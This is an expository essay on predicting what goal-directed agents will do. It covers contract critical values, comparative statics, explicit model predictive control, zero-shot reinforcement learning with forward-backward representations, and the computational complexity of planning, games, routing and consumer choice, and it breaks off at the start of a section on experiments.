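If the actions don't affect each other, $n$ actions produce at most $n$ critical values. This limit may not hold when one action partly replaces another. Another of Feldman's examples can be recast as a salesman who earns a commission on a £10,000 sale. A phone call costs him £125 and gives a 25 per cent chance of the sale. A visit costs £375 and gives a 50 per cent chance, but a call and a visit together give only 55 per cent, because the visit covers most of what he would say on the phone. Sending a sample costs £1,250 and adds 25 percentage points to whatever else he does.

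Below a commission of 5 per cent he does nothing. At 5 per cent he calls, and at 10 per cent he visits instead. At 25 per cent he both visits and calls, and at 50 per cent he sends the sample as well. So there are four critical values for three actions, and the fact that he calls at 5 per cent doesn't mean he will call at 15.

The salesman's chances of success have the gross substitutes property, so the greedy algorithm finds his best set at any commission. This property also limits the length of the table. At each critical value, he either adds an action or swaps a cheaper one for a more expensive one. If the $n$ actions are numbered from cheapest to most expensive, the sum of the numbers of those he takes rises at every switch. That sum can't exceed $n(n+1)/2$, so there are at most six switches with three actions and 5,050 with 100. For some gross substitutes goals, the number of switches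 does grow with $n^2$. Ultra valuations, the wider class that includes the pair of shoes, have a limit of the same order.

For general submodular goals, the table can have a row for every possible set of actions. Feldman describes a construction in which all $2^n - 1$ non-empty sets are best at some share. The call and the visit are a small example, since the call alone, the visit alone and both together are each best at some commission. With 60 actions, the table could have about $1.15 \times 10^{18}$ rows.

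A client may not need the whole table, though. Suppose she can find out which actions the contractor would take at any list of prices for them, and extra actions never reduce the chance of success. She can then get within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of her best income with a number of such questions that grows with $n^2/\varepsilon$, where $n$ is the number of actions. For 60 actions and an error of 1 per cent, that is some multiple of 360,000. If she doesn't know the contractor's costs but has data on similar contractors, the number she needs to observe to pick a good share grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of critical values, which is only about 60 in base 2 even for $10^{18}$ values.

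### Predicting only the direction of change

Sometimes we can predict which way the agent will move without working out its choice at any setting. Suppose the actions reinforce each other, so that each one adds at least as much to the probability of success when more of the others are in place. Then a higher share can add actions but never removes any.

To see why, suppose a higher share led the contractor to drop a group of actions, $R$. At the lower share, $R$ was worth its cost alongside the actions he has kept. At the higher share, the same increase in the probability of success earns him more, and the actions he kept, along with any he added, still reinforce $R$. So $R$ is still worth its cost, and he had no reason to drop it.

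With $n$ actions that reinforce each other, there are therefore at most $n$ critical values. We can also use one observation to predict behaviour in many other settings. Suppose a restaurant manager bears her own costs, and advertising and longer opening hours make each other more worthwhile. If she advertises when she gets 20 per cent of the takings, she will still advertise at 30 per cent, and her hours won't get shorter. We don't need to know what advertising or longer hours cost. The condition fails for the salesman, because the visit makes the call less useful, and he drops the call when his commission goes up.

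Economists call this kind of reasoning monotone comparative statics. Donald Topkis worked out the basic conditions in the 1970s. In 1994, Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon weakened them by showing that the size of the gains doesn't matter, as long as a step up that is worthwhile at one setting stays worthwhile at higher settings and when the agent does more of everything else. So we can predict which way the agent's choices will move if we know how it ranks its options, even without its exact scores.

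We can't use this method to predict how far the agent will move. If several choices tie for best, only the highest and lowest of them are sure not to fall, so an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily might move down.

### When the goal varies continuously

Sometimes the best option changes gradually with the goal, so a table of fixed answers won't do, but a table of formulas may. Recall the agent whose cost at each step is the square of its distance from a target plus the square of its move. Suppose it has two moves left and can move at most one unit at a time. Its best moves towards the target are:

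| Distance $x$ from the target | First move | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1.67 | $0.6x$ | $0.2x$ |
| 1.67 to 3 | 1 | $(x-1)/2$ |
| more than 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only the distance between the agent and the target matters, so these three rows cover every target and starting point. If the agent is on the other side of the target, the moves are reversed.

This is a quadratic program, a convex problem with a quadratic score and linear constraints. Once we know which constraints bind, the KKT conditions become linear equations, so the best moves are linear in $x$. The formula changes only when a constraint starts or stops binding, so the full solution is piecewise linear, with one formula for each region.

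Control engineers use this in model predictive control, where the controller plans several steps ahead, takes the first step, and then plans again. A fast machine may leave too little time to solve a new problem at every step, so engineers can solve it for all states beforehand and store the formulas. The controller then only has to find which region it is in. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020) warn in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* that in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints. In the example, each move can be at its limit in either direction or somewhere in between. Two moves allow nine combinations, of which five occur, but 20 moves allow about 3.5 billion.

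A neural network can sometimes store the pieces more compactly. In many networks, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. The output of such a network is also made of linear pieces, and even a small network can have a great many of them. *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (Lupu and Necoara, 2024) proved that networks whose units cut off at both a lower and an upper limit can reproduce a controller's stored solution exactly. The number of units they need still depends on the number of pieces, so this doesn't remove the exponential growth.

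They also designed networks that imitate a search. Each layer takes one step of gradient descent and cuts any move that exceeds its limit back to that limit, so a 20-layer network can take 20 steps. The guaranteed maximum distance from the best plan shrinks by a constant factor with each step. A fast network may therefore be doing a short search rather than recalling a prepared answer.

### Learning the answers from examples

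If a table would be too long, a predictor can train a model on many instances of a problem and use it to guess the solution to a new one. Amos (2022) calls this amortised optimisation in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. In one of his examples, which is part of a system that learns to compress images of handwritten digits, a trained model handles 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

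Some models go straight from a description of the problem to an answer without evaluating the score. Amos thinks these work best if the solutions follow a predictable pattern, each contains at most hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the problems aren't too varied. Other models make a guess and then improve it with a few steps of ordinary optimisation, which takes more computation per problem but uses information about the particular problem.

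A learned answer comes without a guarantee, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. If the agent minimises a smooth function without constraints, and the function's curvature is at least $m$ in every direction, then an answer where the slope is $g$ has a score within $g^2/(2m)$ of the best. For $g = 0.1$ and $m = 2$, that is 0.0025. A predictor can accept the answers for which this bound is small enough and use the others as starting points for a search.

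### One representation for every reward

Working backwards through states gives the best policy for one reward. If the reward may change, it is useful to prepare for every possible reward in advance, which researchers call zero-shot reinforcement learning. A program first learns how its world works without being told its task, then must act well for a new reward without further training or planning.

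For one fixed policy, this preparation is simple. We work out how often the policy will visit each state, counting later visits for less. To get the policy's value under any reward, we multiply each state's count by the reward there and add up the results. But different rewards call for different policies. The small test maze in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) has only 104 states and four actions, yet it allows about $4 \times 10^{62}$ policies.

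Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier developed in 2021, avoid listing the policies. A program learns two functions. The backward function $B(s)$ turns each state into a list of $d$ numbers. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ gives another list of $d$ numbers for each state, each action and each goal vector $z$. To turn a reward $r$ into a goal vector, we average $r(s)B(s)$ over the states in the training data. The agent then takes the action for which

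$$F(s,a,z) \cdot z$$

is largest, where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

Training adjusts $F$ and $B$ until $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')$ equals the discounted number of visits to state $s'$ by an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy for $z$, divided by how common $s'$ is in the data. Multiplying these visits by the reward and summing over $s'$ gives the value of the action. Because $F(s,a,z)$ is the same for every $s'$, we can take it out of the sum, and what remains is $z$. So $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$ is the value of the action under the policy for $z$. That policy always picks the action with the highest value, so it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is optimal.

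Suppose a robot stands at a junction, enters one of three rooms, and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, it makes 9 discounted visits to the room it enters. Let $B$ be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for the three rooms, and suppose each room makes up a third of the data. The forward function for entering a room is then 27 times that room's $B$. If the rewards are 5, 2 and 0, the goal vector $z$ is (1.67, 0.67, 0). The three actions score 45, 18 and 0, which are the correct values, so the robot enters the first room. For any other reward, we only recalculate the three numbers in $z$.

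### What happens with fewer numbers

Real problems have far too many states for $B$ to give each one its own number, so the program has to compress them. Suppose that in the example $B$ has only two numbers per room, (1, 0) for the first, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. A reward of 1 in each of the first two rooms gives the goal vector (0.33, 0.33), but so does a reward of 1 in the third room only, so the robot will do the same thing for both goals, which is wrong for at least one of them.

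Longer lists reduce this error but make the functions harder to learn. Di Ventura and colleagues could measure both effects because their maze was small enough to solve exactly. As the lists got longer, the compression error fell and the error from imperfect learning rose. They compared forward-backward representations with two other approaches, one of which stores a set of policies and picks the best at each step. All three traded one source of error for another, and their total errors were similar.

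Training on random goals also works less well with longer lists. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) note in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that a long random goal vector usually rewards things the agent can barely affect, so all policies score nearly the same. They proved that, for a random goal, the average variance between the scores of different policies equals a total that depends on what the agent can do, divided by the list length $d$. If that total stays the same, lengthening the lists from 50 to 1,000 numbers makes the variance 20 times smaller, and noise hides the differences the program needs to learn from.

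Their remedy is to take training goals from stretches of behaviour recorded in the data. This improved scores by an average of 20 per cent across seven methods and three simulated robots. On two of the robots, the usual methods almost completely failed with lists of 750 or more numbers, while the new version kept working.

### Scores on simulated robots

ExORL, a common benchmark, provides records of simulated robots that explored without a particular task. After training on these records, a program receives the reward for a task it hasn't seen, such as walking, running or doing a flip. In *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) compared forward-backward representations with BREEZE, their improved version, which keeps the agent closer to actions that appear in the records and uses more powerful networks. The table gives average scores on one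 set of records, with a maximum of 1,000 for the walker and the quadruped.

| | Forward-backward, all records | BREEZE, all records | Forward-backward, 100,000 steps | BREEZE, 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 661 | 693 | 264 | 525 |
| Quadruped | 671 | 725 | 176 | 474 |
| Robot arm | 32 | 84 | 7 | 36 |

These are the best scores reached at any point in training, which favours the method because someone using it on a new task wouldn't know when to stop. They show that one round of preparation can produce reasonable behaviour for several unseen goals. The scores depend heavily on the amount of data, and the arm, which has to reach for particular points, does badly throughout.

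The amount of data matters because the program has to estimate the value of actions that are missing from the data. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward representations overestimate these values when the dataset is small or lacks variety. In one test, he deleted every leftward move from the data and tested the program on reaching two places. It overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither place, but a version that lowered its estimates for unfamiliar actions reached both.

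Predicting where the agent will go, rather than which action it will take, raises a further problem. In principle, $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')$ forecasts how much time the agent will spend in each state, but Zheng and colleagues found that many of these estimates for the walker were enormous or negative. The agent still scored 661, probably because choosing well only requires ranking the actions correctly. Used directly as a forecast, the estimates would be badly misleading, though the negative values make the error easy to detect, since an agent can't spend negative time in a state.

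### Goals that don't add up over states

The method also assumes that the goal is a sum of rewards for the states the agent visits. Some other goals can be rewritten in this form. "Collect the parcel, then deliver it" becomes a sum of rewards if the state records whether the agent has the parcel. For a goal that can't be rewritten, Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give the example of a world with one state and two actions, where the agent's goal is to take both actions equally often. However the two actions are rewarded, an even mixture never earns more than always taking the best one. The standard method picks the action with the highest score, so it may take the same one every time.

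They therefore train the agent with a bonus for acting randomly, so that it learns policies with every degree of randomness. They prove that, under ideal conditions, these policies include a nearly optimal one for any goal that is a smooth function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

The proof doesn't give a formula for the right goal vector, so the program has to search for one for each new goal. In a simple test world, the search tried 1,024 vectors per goal, using a separate model to estimate what each policy would do. For ordinary goals, the standard and new versions both scored 0.99 out of 1. For exploring as widely as possible, the standard version scored 0.37 and the new one 0.90, so preparation still helps with such goals.

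### An agent that can pursue many goals has learned its world

In their 2025 paper *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does reasonably well at a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned what its actions lead to. Its choices contain enough information to work out how likely each action is to lead to each state.

Suppose a lever works 70 per cent of the time, and we give an agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the lever work on more than $k$ of 100 pulls, or press a red button and then have it work on at most $k$ of them. A competent agent presses green if $k$ is 69 or less and red if $k$ is 70 or more. The proof uses this switching point, called a critical value, to estimate how reliable the lever is. We can find it in about seven questions by halving the range of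 $k$ each time. A less competent agent may switch at a slightly different point, but the error shrinks as the number of pulls grows.

This doesn't work for agents that can only pursue immediate goals. To choose between two levers for a single pull, an agent only needs to know which is more reliable, so its choice doesn't reveal how reliable either one is.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, and that the rules of the world don't change. It shows that someone could extract a model of the world from the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores one in a form we could easily read. We could therefore question a sufficiently capable agent about some goals, recover the probabilities, and use them to predict what a different agent in the same world will do.

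### Who pays, and when it is worth paying

The people who do the computation in advance are often not the ones who use the results. A manufacturer solves the control problem once and stores the solution in every machine it sells. A laboratory collects the data and trains the network, and a user with a new goal only has to evaluate its reward on a few thousand states. Chess networks that choose moves without searching also rely on computation done during training.

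If preparation takes computing time $P$, solving one instance from scratch takes $s$, and looking up an answer takes $q$, preparation saves time when there are more than $P/(s-q)$ questions. With 100 critical values, a contractor's table takes up to 201 calculations, so a predictor who will only be asked about 50 shares should solve those 50 separately. In the digit-image example, if training took a day, it would save time overall after about 10,800 batches of problems.

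Working out the optimum in advance can also be worthwhile when answers are needed quickly. A controller that has a millisecond to act can't use a method that takes a second, even if it has few questions to answer. Similarly, a language model that has to answer in one pass through its layers can't use a method that needs more computation than that, though it may have learned the answers to similar problems during training.

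The prepared answers are valid only while the agent's options stay the same. If one of the contractor's costs changes, all his critical values may change. If a new road opens, the commuter's table is out of date even though her goal is the same. A predictor should therefore occasionally solve a few questions from scratch and compare the results with the prepared answers. If they differ only near a critical value, the cause is probably a small error in the numbers. If they differ far from any critical value, the world has probably changed, or the goal lies outside the family that the predictor prepared for.

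## How many real tasks have these structures

A predictor can exactly solve the problems facing a company laying cable and a driver with a list of road prices. Many tasks are less neatly structured. The table sorts thirteen of them, using a simple version of each and assuming a competent agent.

| Task | Structure that helps | What the goal fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating a room | Target within reach | The temperature | When the heater runs |
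| Travelling to an address | Target, and working backwards for the cheapest route | The destination and the cost | Which of several equal routes |
| Dividing a budget among divisible goods | Convex | The best amount of each | Small departures, which cost almost nothing |
| Restoring power after a fault | Greedy | Which lines get power, and in how few steps | Which switches, if several sets tie |
| Hiring for separate posts | Assignment | The best total, and usually who gets which post | Choices between similar candidates |
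| Taking a penalty kick | Linear program | The chance of scoring, and how often to aim each way | The next kick |
| Trading | Convex, if all buyers have gross substitutes valuations | Prices, or a range of them, and often who buys what | Everything, if no prices balance the market |
| Buying whole items | None in general | A bound on the best score | The basket |
| Scheduling shifts | None once the rules interlock | That someone covers each shift, if that is possible | Who works when |
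| Routing deliveries | None, but many instances are solvable | That the parcels arrive, and roughly how long the round takes | The order |
| Negotiating | None in general | Limits on any deal | The price, and whether there is a deal |
| Playing chess | Working backwards, with far too many states | That the stronger player will probably win | The moves and the final position |
| Running a firm | None for the whole | The direction of some responses | Most decisions |

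One detail can move a task to a different class. If each employee works one shift and each shift needs one person, scheduling is an assignment problem like hiring. It can become NP-hard when people's hours have to fit together, as in school timetables. Shimon Even, Alon Itai and Adi Shamir proved in 1976 that deciding whether a set of lessons fits into three hours is NP-complete when some teachers are free for only two of them.

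### What pushes a task out of the easy classes

Indivisible options make a task non-convex, as they did for the agent packing a 10 kg load. They don't always make it hard, because it may still have a greedy or assignment structure, as hiring does. But a task that can be solved in polynomial time may still be impractical to solve. In *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, Helmert (2006) studied a workshop with eight machines that paint, polish and drill objects. He proved that a computer can find the best schedule in polynomial time, but the number of steps in his method grows roughly as the number of objects to the power 614,400, which he says isn't practical. If the machines and what they do vary from one instance to another, the problem is NP-complete even with only three machines.

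Items that are worth more together cause problems in markets as well as for single shoppers. Suppose two speakers are for sale. Anna would pay £30 for the pair but nothing for one, and Ben would pay £20 for one but nothing extra for the second. If Anna gets both, each must cost at least £20 to keep Ben from buying, but she won't pay £40. If Ben gets one, nobody wants the other, so its price falls to zero. Ben would then prefer the free one, unless his own is also free, in which case Anna would want both. No prices balance supply and demand, so there is no equilibrium to predict.

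This can't happen if every buyer has a gross substitutes valuation. *Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (Paes Leme and Wong, 2015) shows how to find the balancing prices, and who buys what, in polynomial time. The prices minimize a convex function whose slope for each good is the gap between supply and demand. A predictor can therefore find them by observing total demand at different prices, without knowing what any single buyer wants. The number of observations grows roughly in proportion to the number of goods and doesn't depend on the number of buyers. The paper's example is Berkeley, which has about 350 restaurants and more than 120,000 people. If only one way of sharing out the goods is best, there are prices at which each buyer has a single favourite bundle and the market clears. Otherwise the prices leave ties that someone has to break.

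Having many state variables is a separate problem, even with only one agent. In *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks*, Helmert (2006) analysed a model of airport ground traffic in which safety rules stop aircraft from occupying neighbouring stretches of taxiway. Twenty aircraft on 100 stretches have about $10^{39}$ possible arrangements, including unsafe ones. Helmert proved that deciding whether every aircraft can reach its parking place is PSPACE-complete, and that the shortest plan may have exponentially many moves. His proof uses layouts that encode a sliding puzzle, which real airports presumably avoid.

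Hidden information makes outcomes uncertain even when the goals are simple. Suppose a seller will accept any price above £8,000 for a car and a buyer will pay up to £10,000. Someone who knows both limits can predict that any sale will be for between £8,000 and £10,000, but not the exact price. The deal may also fall through, because each side hides its limit and may hold out for too good a price. Better bargaining can't always prevent this. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if each side's limit is private and it is uncertain whether a deal would benefit both, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever both could gain.

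### When other agents respond

The best option for one agent often depends on what the others do. This is easiest to handle in a zero-sum game with two players, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a footballer's chances of scoring a penalty are as follows, with both directions from the kicker's point of view:

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 50% | 90% |
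| Kick right | 90% | 30% |

If the kicker goes left with probability $p$, his chance of scoring is $0.9 - 0.4p$ when the goalkeeper dives left and $0.3 + 0.6p$ when she dives right. He chooses $p$ to get the largest $v$ that is no greater than either of these. This is a linear program, and its solution is $p = 0.6$ and $v = 0.66$. By the same reasoning, the goalkeeper can hold him to 66 per cent by diving left 60 per cent of the time. We can therefore predict the scoring rate between two competent players, but not where the next kick will go. If each side had 100 options, the program would have 101 variables and would still be easy to solve.

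In other games, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has one, if players can choose at random as the kicker does. But a game may have several. If two colleagues want to have lunch together at either of two cafés, it is an equilibrium for both to go to the first and also for both to go to the second, and their goals don't determine which they will choose.

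Finding even one equilibrium can be hard. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved the same for two-player games. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, because a chain of steps from a known starting point must end somewhere, but the chain can be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of these problems, which are the PPAD-complete ones. Asking for a particular kind of equilibrium is harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which each player gets at least a given score.

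These results affect the players as well as the predictor. The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if a laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. If so, the equilibrium is a poor forecast in the hard cases, even for someone who could calculate it. A trusted adviser can make the problem easier by giving the players private recommendations that none of them gains by ignoring, much as drivers follow traffic lights. Solving a linear program gives a good set of recommendations.

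Although chess is a zero-sum game, its linear program would need a variable for every complete plan of play. Working backwards through positions avoids this, but with roughly $10^{44}$ legal positions, the table would be too large for a predictor to compute. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess generalized to boards of any size is EXPTIME-complete, so no method can solve it in polynomial time. Their theorem doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed size.

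### Planning problems, sorted

Helmert sorted the test problems from two international competitions for planning programs, held in 2002 and 2004, by how hard they are:

| | Test problems |
|---|---|
| The best plan is easy to find | Restoring a power supply; two puzzles about bringing communicating processes to a standstill |
| Some plan is easy to find, but the best is NP-hard | Moving crates between depots; drivers and lorries; passenger flights; planetary rovers; satellites |
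| Finding any plan is NP-hard | Pumping oil products through pipelines |
| Finding any plan is PSPACE-complete | Airport ground traffic; bringing communicating processes to a standstill in general |

In the power problem, part of an electricity network is faulty, and the agent has to reconnect as many lines as possible without powering a faulty one. It first lets the affected circuit breakers open, then opens every switch between a faulty line and a line that can have power. Then it closes one safe switch at a time, choosing any that brings power to at least one more line. This greedy plan is as short as possible because the last stage is the cable problem again, with each switch the agent has to close counting as one step. If one switch could join more than two lines, finding the shortest plan would be NP-complete. The power problem was still very hard for general planning programs, so an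 agent won't necessarily use a helpful structure when a problem has one.

The satellite problem is typical of the middle group. Suppose satellites have to take 100 pictures. An agent can take the pictures one at a time, using at most six actions for each: switch on an instrument, turn to a calibration target, calibrate, turn to the subject, take the picture and switch off. Any plan needs at least one action per picture, so a predictor knows that a competent agent will finish in between 100 and 600 actions. Finding the minimum number of actions is NP-hard, however, because one instrument may serve for many pictures and the agent has to choose which instruments to switch on.

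Helmert's thesis shows that finding some plan is easy for all the transport problems he defines if vehicles have unlimited fuel, but NP-hard for all of them if fuel is limited. He suggests that a fuel limit caps the number of journeys, so finding any plan becomes much like finding the shortest. Using many vehicles instead of one doesn't change the complexity class, as long as they all have the same capabilities. A predictor who is sure that the parcels will arrive should therefore check again if fuel becomes scarce.

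The table counts benchmarks by class, so its proportions are weak evidence about tasks in general. About half of the benchmarks in the first four competitions are variations on transport, and the organisers of the fourth looked for a PSPACE-complete one.

### A very large routing problem with a known answer

People have solved some large instances of NP-hard problems exactly. In March 2025, William Cook of the University of Waterloo and colleagues finished computing the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the round trip takes 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. This is the largest instance of the traveling salesman problem based on a road map that anyone has solved, although the University of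 Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a larger one from chip design, solved in 2005–06.

The method starts with a linear program in which the traveller can send half of himself down each of two roads. At every stop, the fractions on the roads he uses must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. The fractions on the roads connecting any group of stops to the rest must also add up to at least two, or the tour could break into separate loops. There is one such rule for every group, so, as with the lamps, the method adds only the rules that the current answer breaks. No tour can be shorter than the answer, and this lower bound rises as the method adds rules. When progress slows, the method picks a road and considers the tours that use it separately from those that don't.

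Finding the best tour took much less time than proving that it was the best. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University found a tour within an hour of receiving the data that was only 0.09 per cent, or 3 hours and 50 minutes, too long. He found a tour of the optimal length the next day. Proving that no shorter tour exists took the whole project three months and 44 years of processor time. An earlier, smaller problem with 49,687 British pubs took 18 months and about 250 years of processor time, and the program split it into 557,271 parts, compared with 2,121 for the Korean bars. Size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and the team that solved the Korean problem asked whether they had just been lucky.

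The first hour's work is probably enough to predict a traveller, since it gives the length of a competent traveller's round to within a tenth of a per cent. The order of the stops is much less certain, because different routes can be almost equally long, as the courier's were.

### Whether ordinary shopping is too hard

Economists usually describe a shopper as choosing the basket she likes best among those she can afford. In *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2015) proved that when goods come in whole units, it is NP-complete to decide whether she can afford a basket with at least a given utility, given the prices, her income and a formula for how much she likes each basket (her utility). They add that finding a nearly best basket is hard too.

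In their example, John spends slightly over $3 every morning on coffee and a newspaper. He dislikes public transport but says he can't afford a car, even at $99 a month. Mary points out that he could pay for one by giving up the coffee and newspaper, and he does. She told him nothing new about prices or cars, but he had never considered that basket. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that more care wouldn't prevent such oversights, because there are too many baskets to consider.

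They don't think every shopper faces this difficulty. A graduate student living on $25,000 a year has few options left after rent and food, and may well compare them all. Once she becomes a professor with several times the income, she has too many to compare. They suggest that well-off households split their budget into categories, follow rules such as saving at least 20 per cent, and otherwise copy households like their own. If that is right, what similar households spend may predict a family's spending better than its own preferences do.

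One objection is that the proof concerns the worst case. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) makes the same objection to a different proof, which concluded that creating human-like AI is intractable. Its example is lists of logical conditions, which are hard in general but easy when each condition has only two variables. Shopping is also easy when each unit of a product adds a fixed amount to the shopper's utility. A computer can work up from a budget of one penny to the full amount, using the best baskets for smaller budgets to find the best one at each step. With a budget of £2,000 and 1,000 products, that takes about 200 million steps, or around a second. The proof needs products whose values depend on each other in complicated ways, or very large numbers. It's an open question how much real tastes are like that.

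The shopper's problem can still be hard if she only wants a basket above some threshold. *The complexity of choice and loss aversion* shows that this problem is also NP-complete, which is unsurprising because the threshold may be as high as the value of the best basket.

The other reply is that the shopper may not have to solve the hard problem at all. In economic theory, her purchases only have to look as if she were maximising some utility; she needn't have a particular formula in her head. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) explains how to test this. A utility that rates all baskets equally fits any record of purchases, so the test has to require that more is always better. Suppose pears cost £2 and apples £1, and a shopper spends £6 on three pears. The next week the prices are reversed, and she spends £6 on three apples. Each week she could have bought the other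 week's basket for half the money, so no such utility fits both purchases. By Afriat's theorem, which the survey covers, such a utility exists whenever the record contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer chains of them.

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, proved that if any utility function fits a record of purchases, so does one that a computer can maximise in strongly polynomial time. So no record of purchases can show that a shopper has solved a hard problem. A simplified case suggests why. If she always strictly preferred what she bought to everything else she could afford, and her choices never contradict each other, we can rank her past baskets. The rule "buy the highest-ranked past basket you can afford" then fits the whole record, and following it takes one price check per basket.

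This reply is less helpful for prediction. Under that rule, she will buy one of her old baskets at new prices, but another utility that fits the record equally well may give a different prediction. The result shows that an easy explanation of the past always exists, but not that it is the shopper's actual goal. John's case is also a problem for this reply. If his income and the prices stayed the same, a utility fits both his months of coffee and his months with a car only if he is exactly indifferent between them, and he wasn't.

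The reply also depends on asking only whether some utility fits. Several closely related questions are hard:

- Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, considers preferences in which the ranking of food baskets, say, doesn't depend on what else the household buys. Economists often assume this, and it would let a household plan each category by itself, but deciding whether a record is consistent with it is computationally hard.
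- Real records usually contain some contradictions. Boodaghians and Vetta (2015), in *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, ask how few purchases one would have to delete to remove them all. With two goods this takes polynomial time, but with three it is NP-complete.
- In games, Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, proved that it is NP-complete in general to decide whether observed play fits a Nash equilibrium for some set of preferences.

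Limits on computation can also narrow the forecast. Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, studies people who make many decisions under uncertainty. He proves that requiring their choices to be both rational and easy to compute gives tighter predictions than requiring rationality alone. His related work connects this to narrow bracketing, the habit of making each decision without considering the others. This habit would help a predictor, because separate decisions are the easiest kind to work out.

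### What minds can compute

Cognitive scientists have a more general version of the same dispute. In *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij (2003) set out the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that minds compute only functions that can be computed with realistic resources. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) conclude from this that a model on which people recognise words or plan movements by computing an NP-hard function is wrong and should be revised. People do these things within seconds or minutes, but, assuming P ≠ NP, computing such a function would take them an astronomically long time on some inputs.

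*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) supports the idea that minds have no special way around hard problems. If people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, they should also be able to factor enormous numbers. The essay even casts doubt on whether unaided people can solve every polynomial-time problem efficiently, so polynomial time may be too generous a limit.

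The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford reject the argument. They point out that birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics, however hard its equations are. Similarly, they say, a theory of optimal behaviour can explain what people do without implying that people calculate the optimum. People only need methods that work, which evolution or long learning may have supplied.

Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish five meanings of behaving "as if" one had calculated, and argue that none removes the problem. One is that the brain reaches the answer by some physical process other than computation. Some people have claimed this for soap films, which seem to find the shortest network connecting a set of points, but those claims have not held up. Another is that evolution did the work beforehand. As with a contractor's table of critical values, this only helps if the answers are few or follow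 a pattern, and nothing could store a separate answer for each of $10^{18}$ baskets.

In another paper, van Rooij and Wright argue that a hard model also can't be defended by saying that people use rules of thumb. If a rule of thumb always gave the model's answer, it would be a fast method for a hard problem. If it sometimes gives a different answer, the model is wrong about what people do in those cases.

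This argument is convincing for describing a mental process exactly, but less so for making a useful forecast. A model that predicts the length of a tour to within 0.09 per cent is good enough for many purposes, even though no traveller computes it. The thesis also depends on which inputs people encounter. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) suggests treating a hardness result as a limit on the size of problem that a system can solve comfortably, rather than as a reason to rule out the problem altogether.

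Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, agrees that polynomial time is too strict a test and proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead. A problem passes this test if its difficulty grows quickly only with some quantity that stays small in practice. One example is choosing pizza toppings, a problem discussed in van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues' *Cognition and Intractability*. If any of 60 toppings may clash with or improve any other, there are about $10^{18}$ combinations to consider. But if only ten of them affect each other, one can try the 1,024 combinations of those ten and decide on each of the other 50 separately. Adding 100 more toppings that don't interact would add only 100 easy decisions.

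*Tractability and the computational mind* reports several cases in which people manage tasks that the polynomial-time version of the thesis would rule out and the fixed-parameter version allows. It also describes a social reasoning task whose difficulty for people doesn't match its computational difficulty. Complexity classes may therefore be a poor guide to which tasks people will get wrong.

A predictor can use the pizza calculation as a test by counting how many of an agent's choices affect each other. For a household, a small shop or a single delivery round, the number may be small enough to try every combination of those choices and settle the rest separately. For a large firm, the number is probably too high. But if the tractable cognition thesis is right, the people running the firm still follow some procedure that takes a realistic amount of time, and a predictor who knows that procedure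 and has the same information can replay it just as quickly. The firm may then be easier to predict from this procedure than from its goal.

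## How well outcomes are predicted from goals in practice

Experiments can partly answer whether a goal predicts what an agent does. In the simplest ones, an observer watches someone move and has to say where that person is going.

### Reading a goal from a few steps

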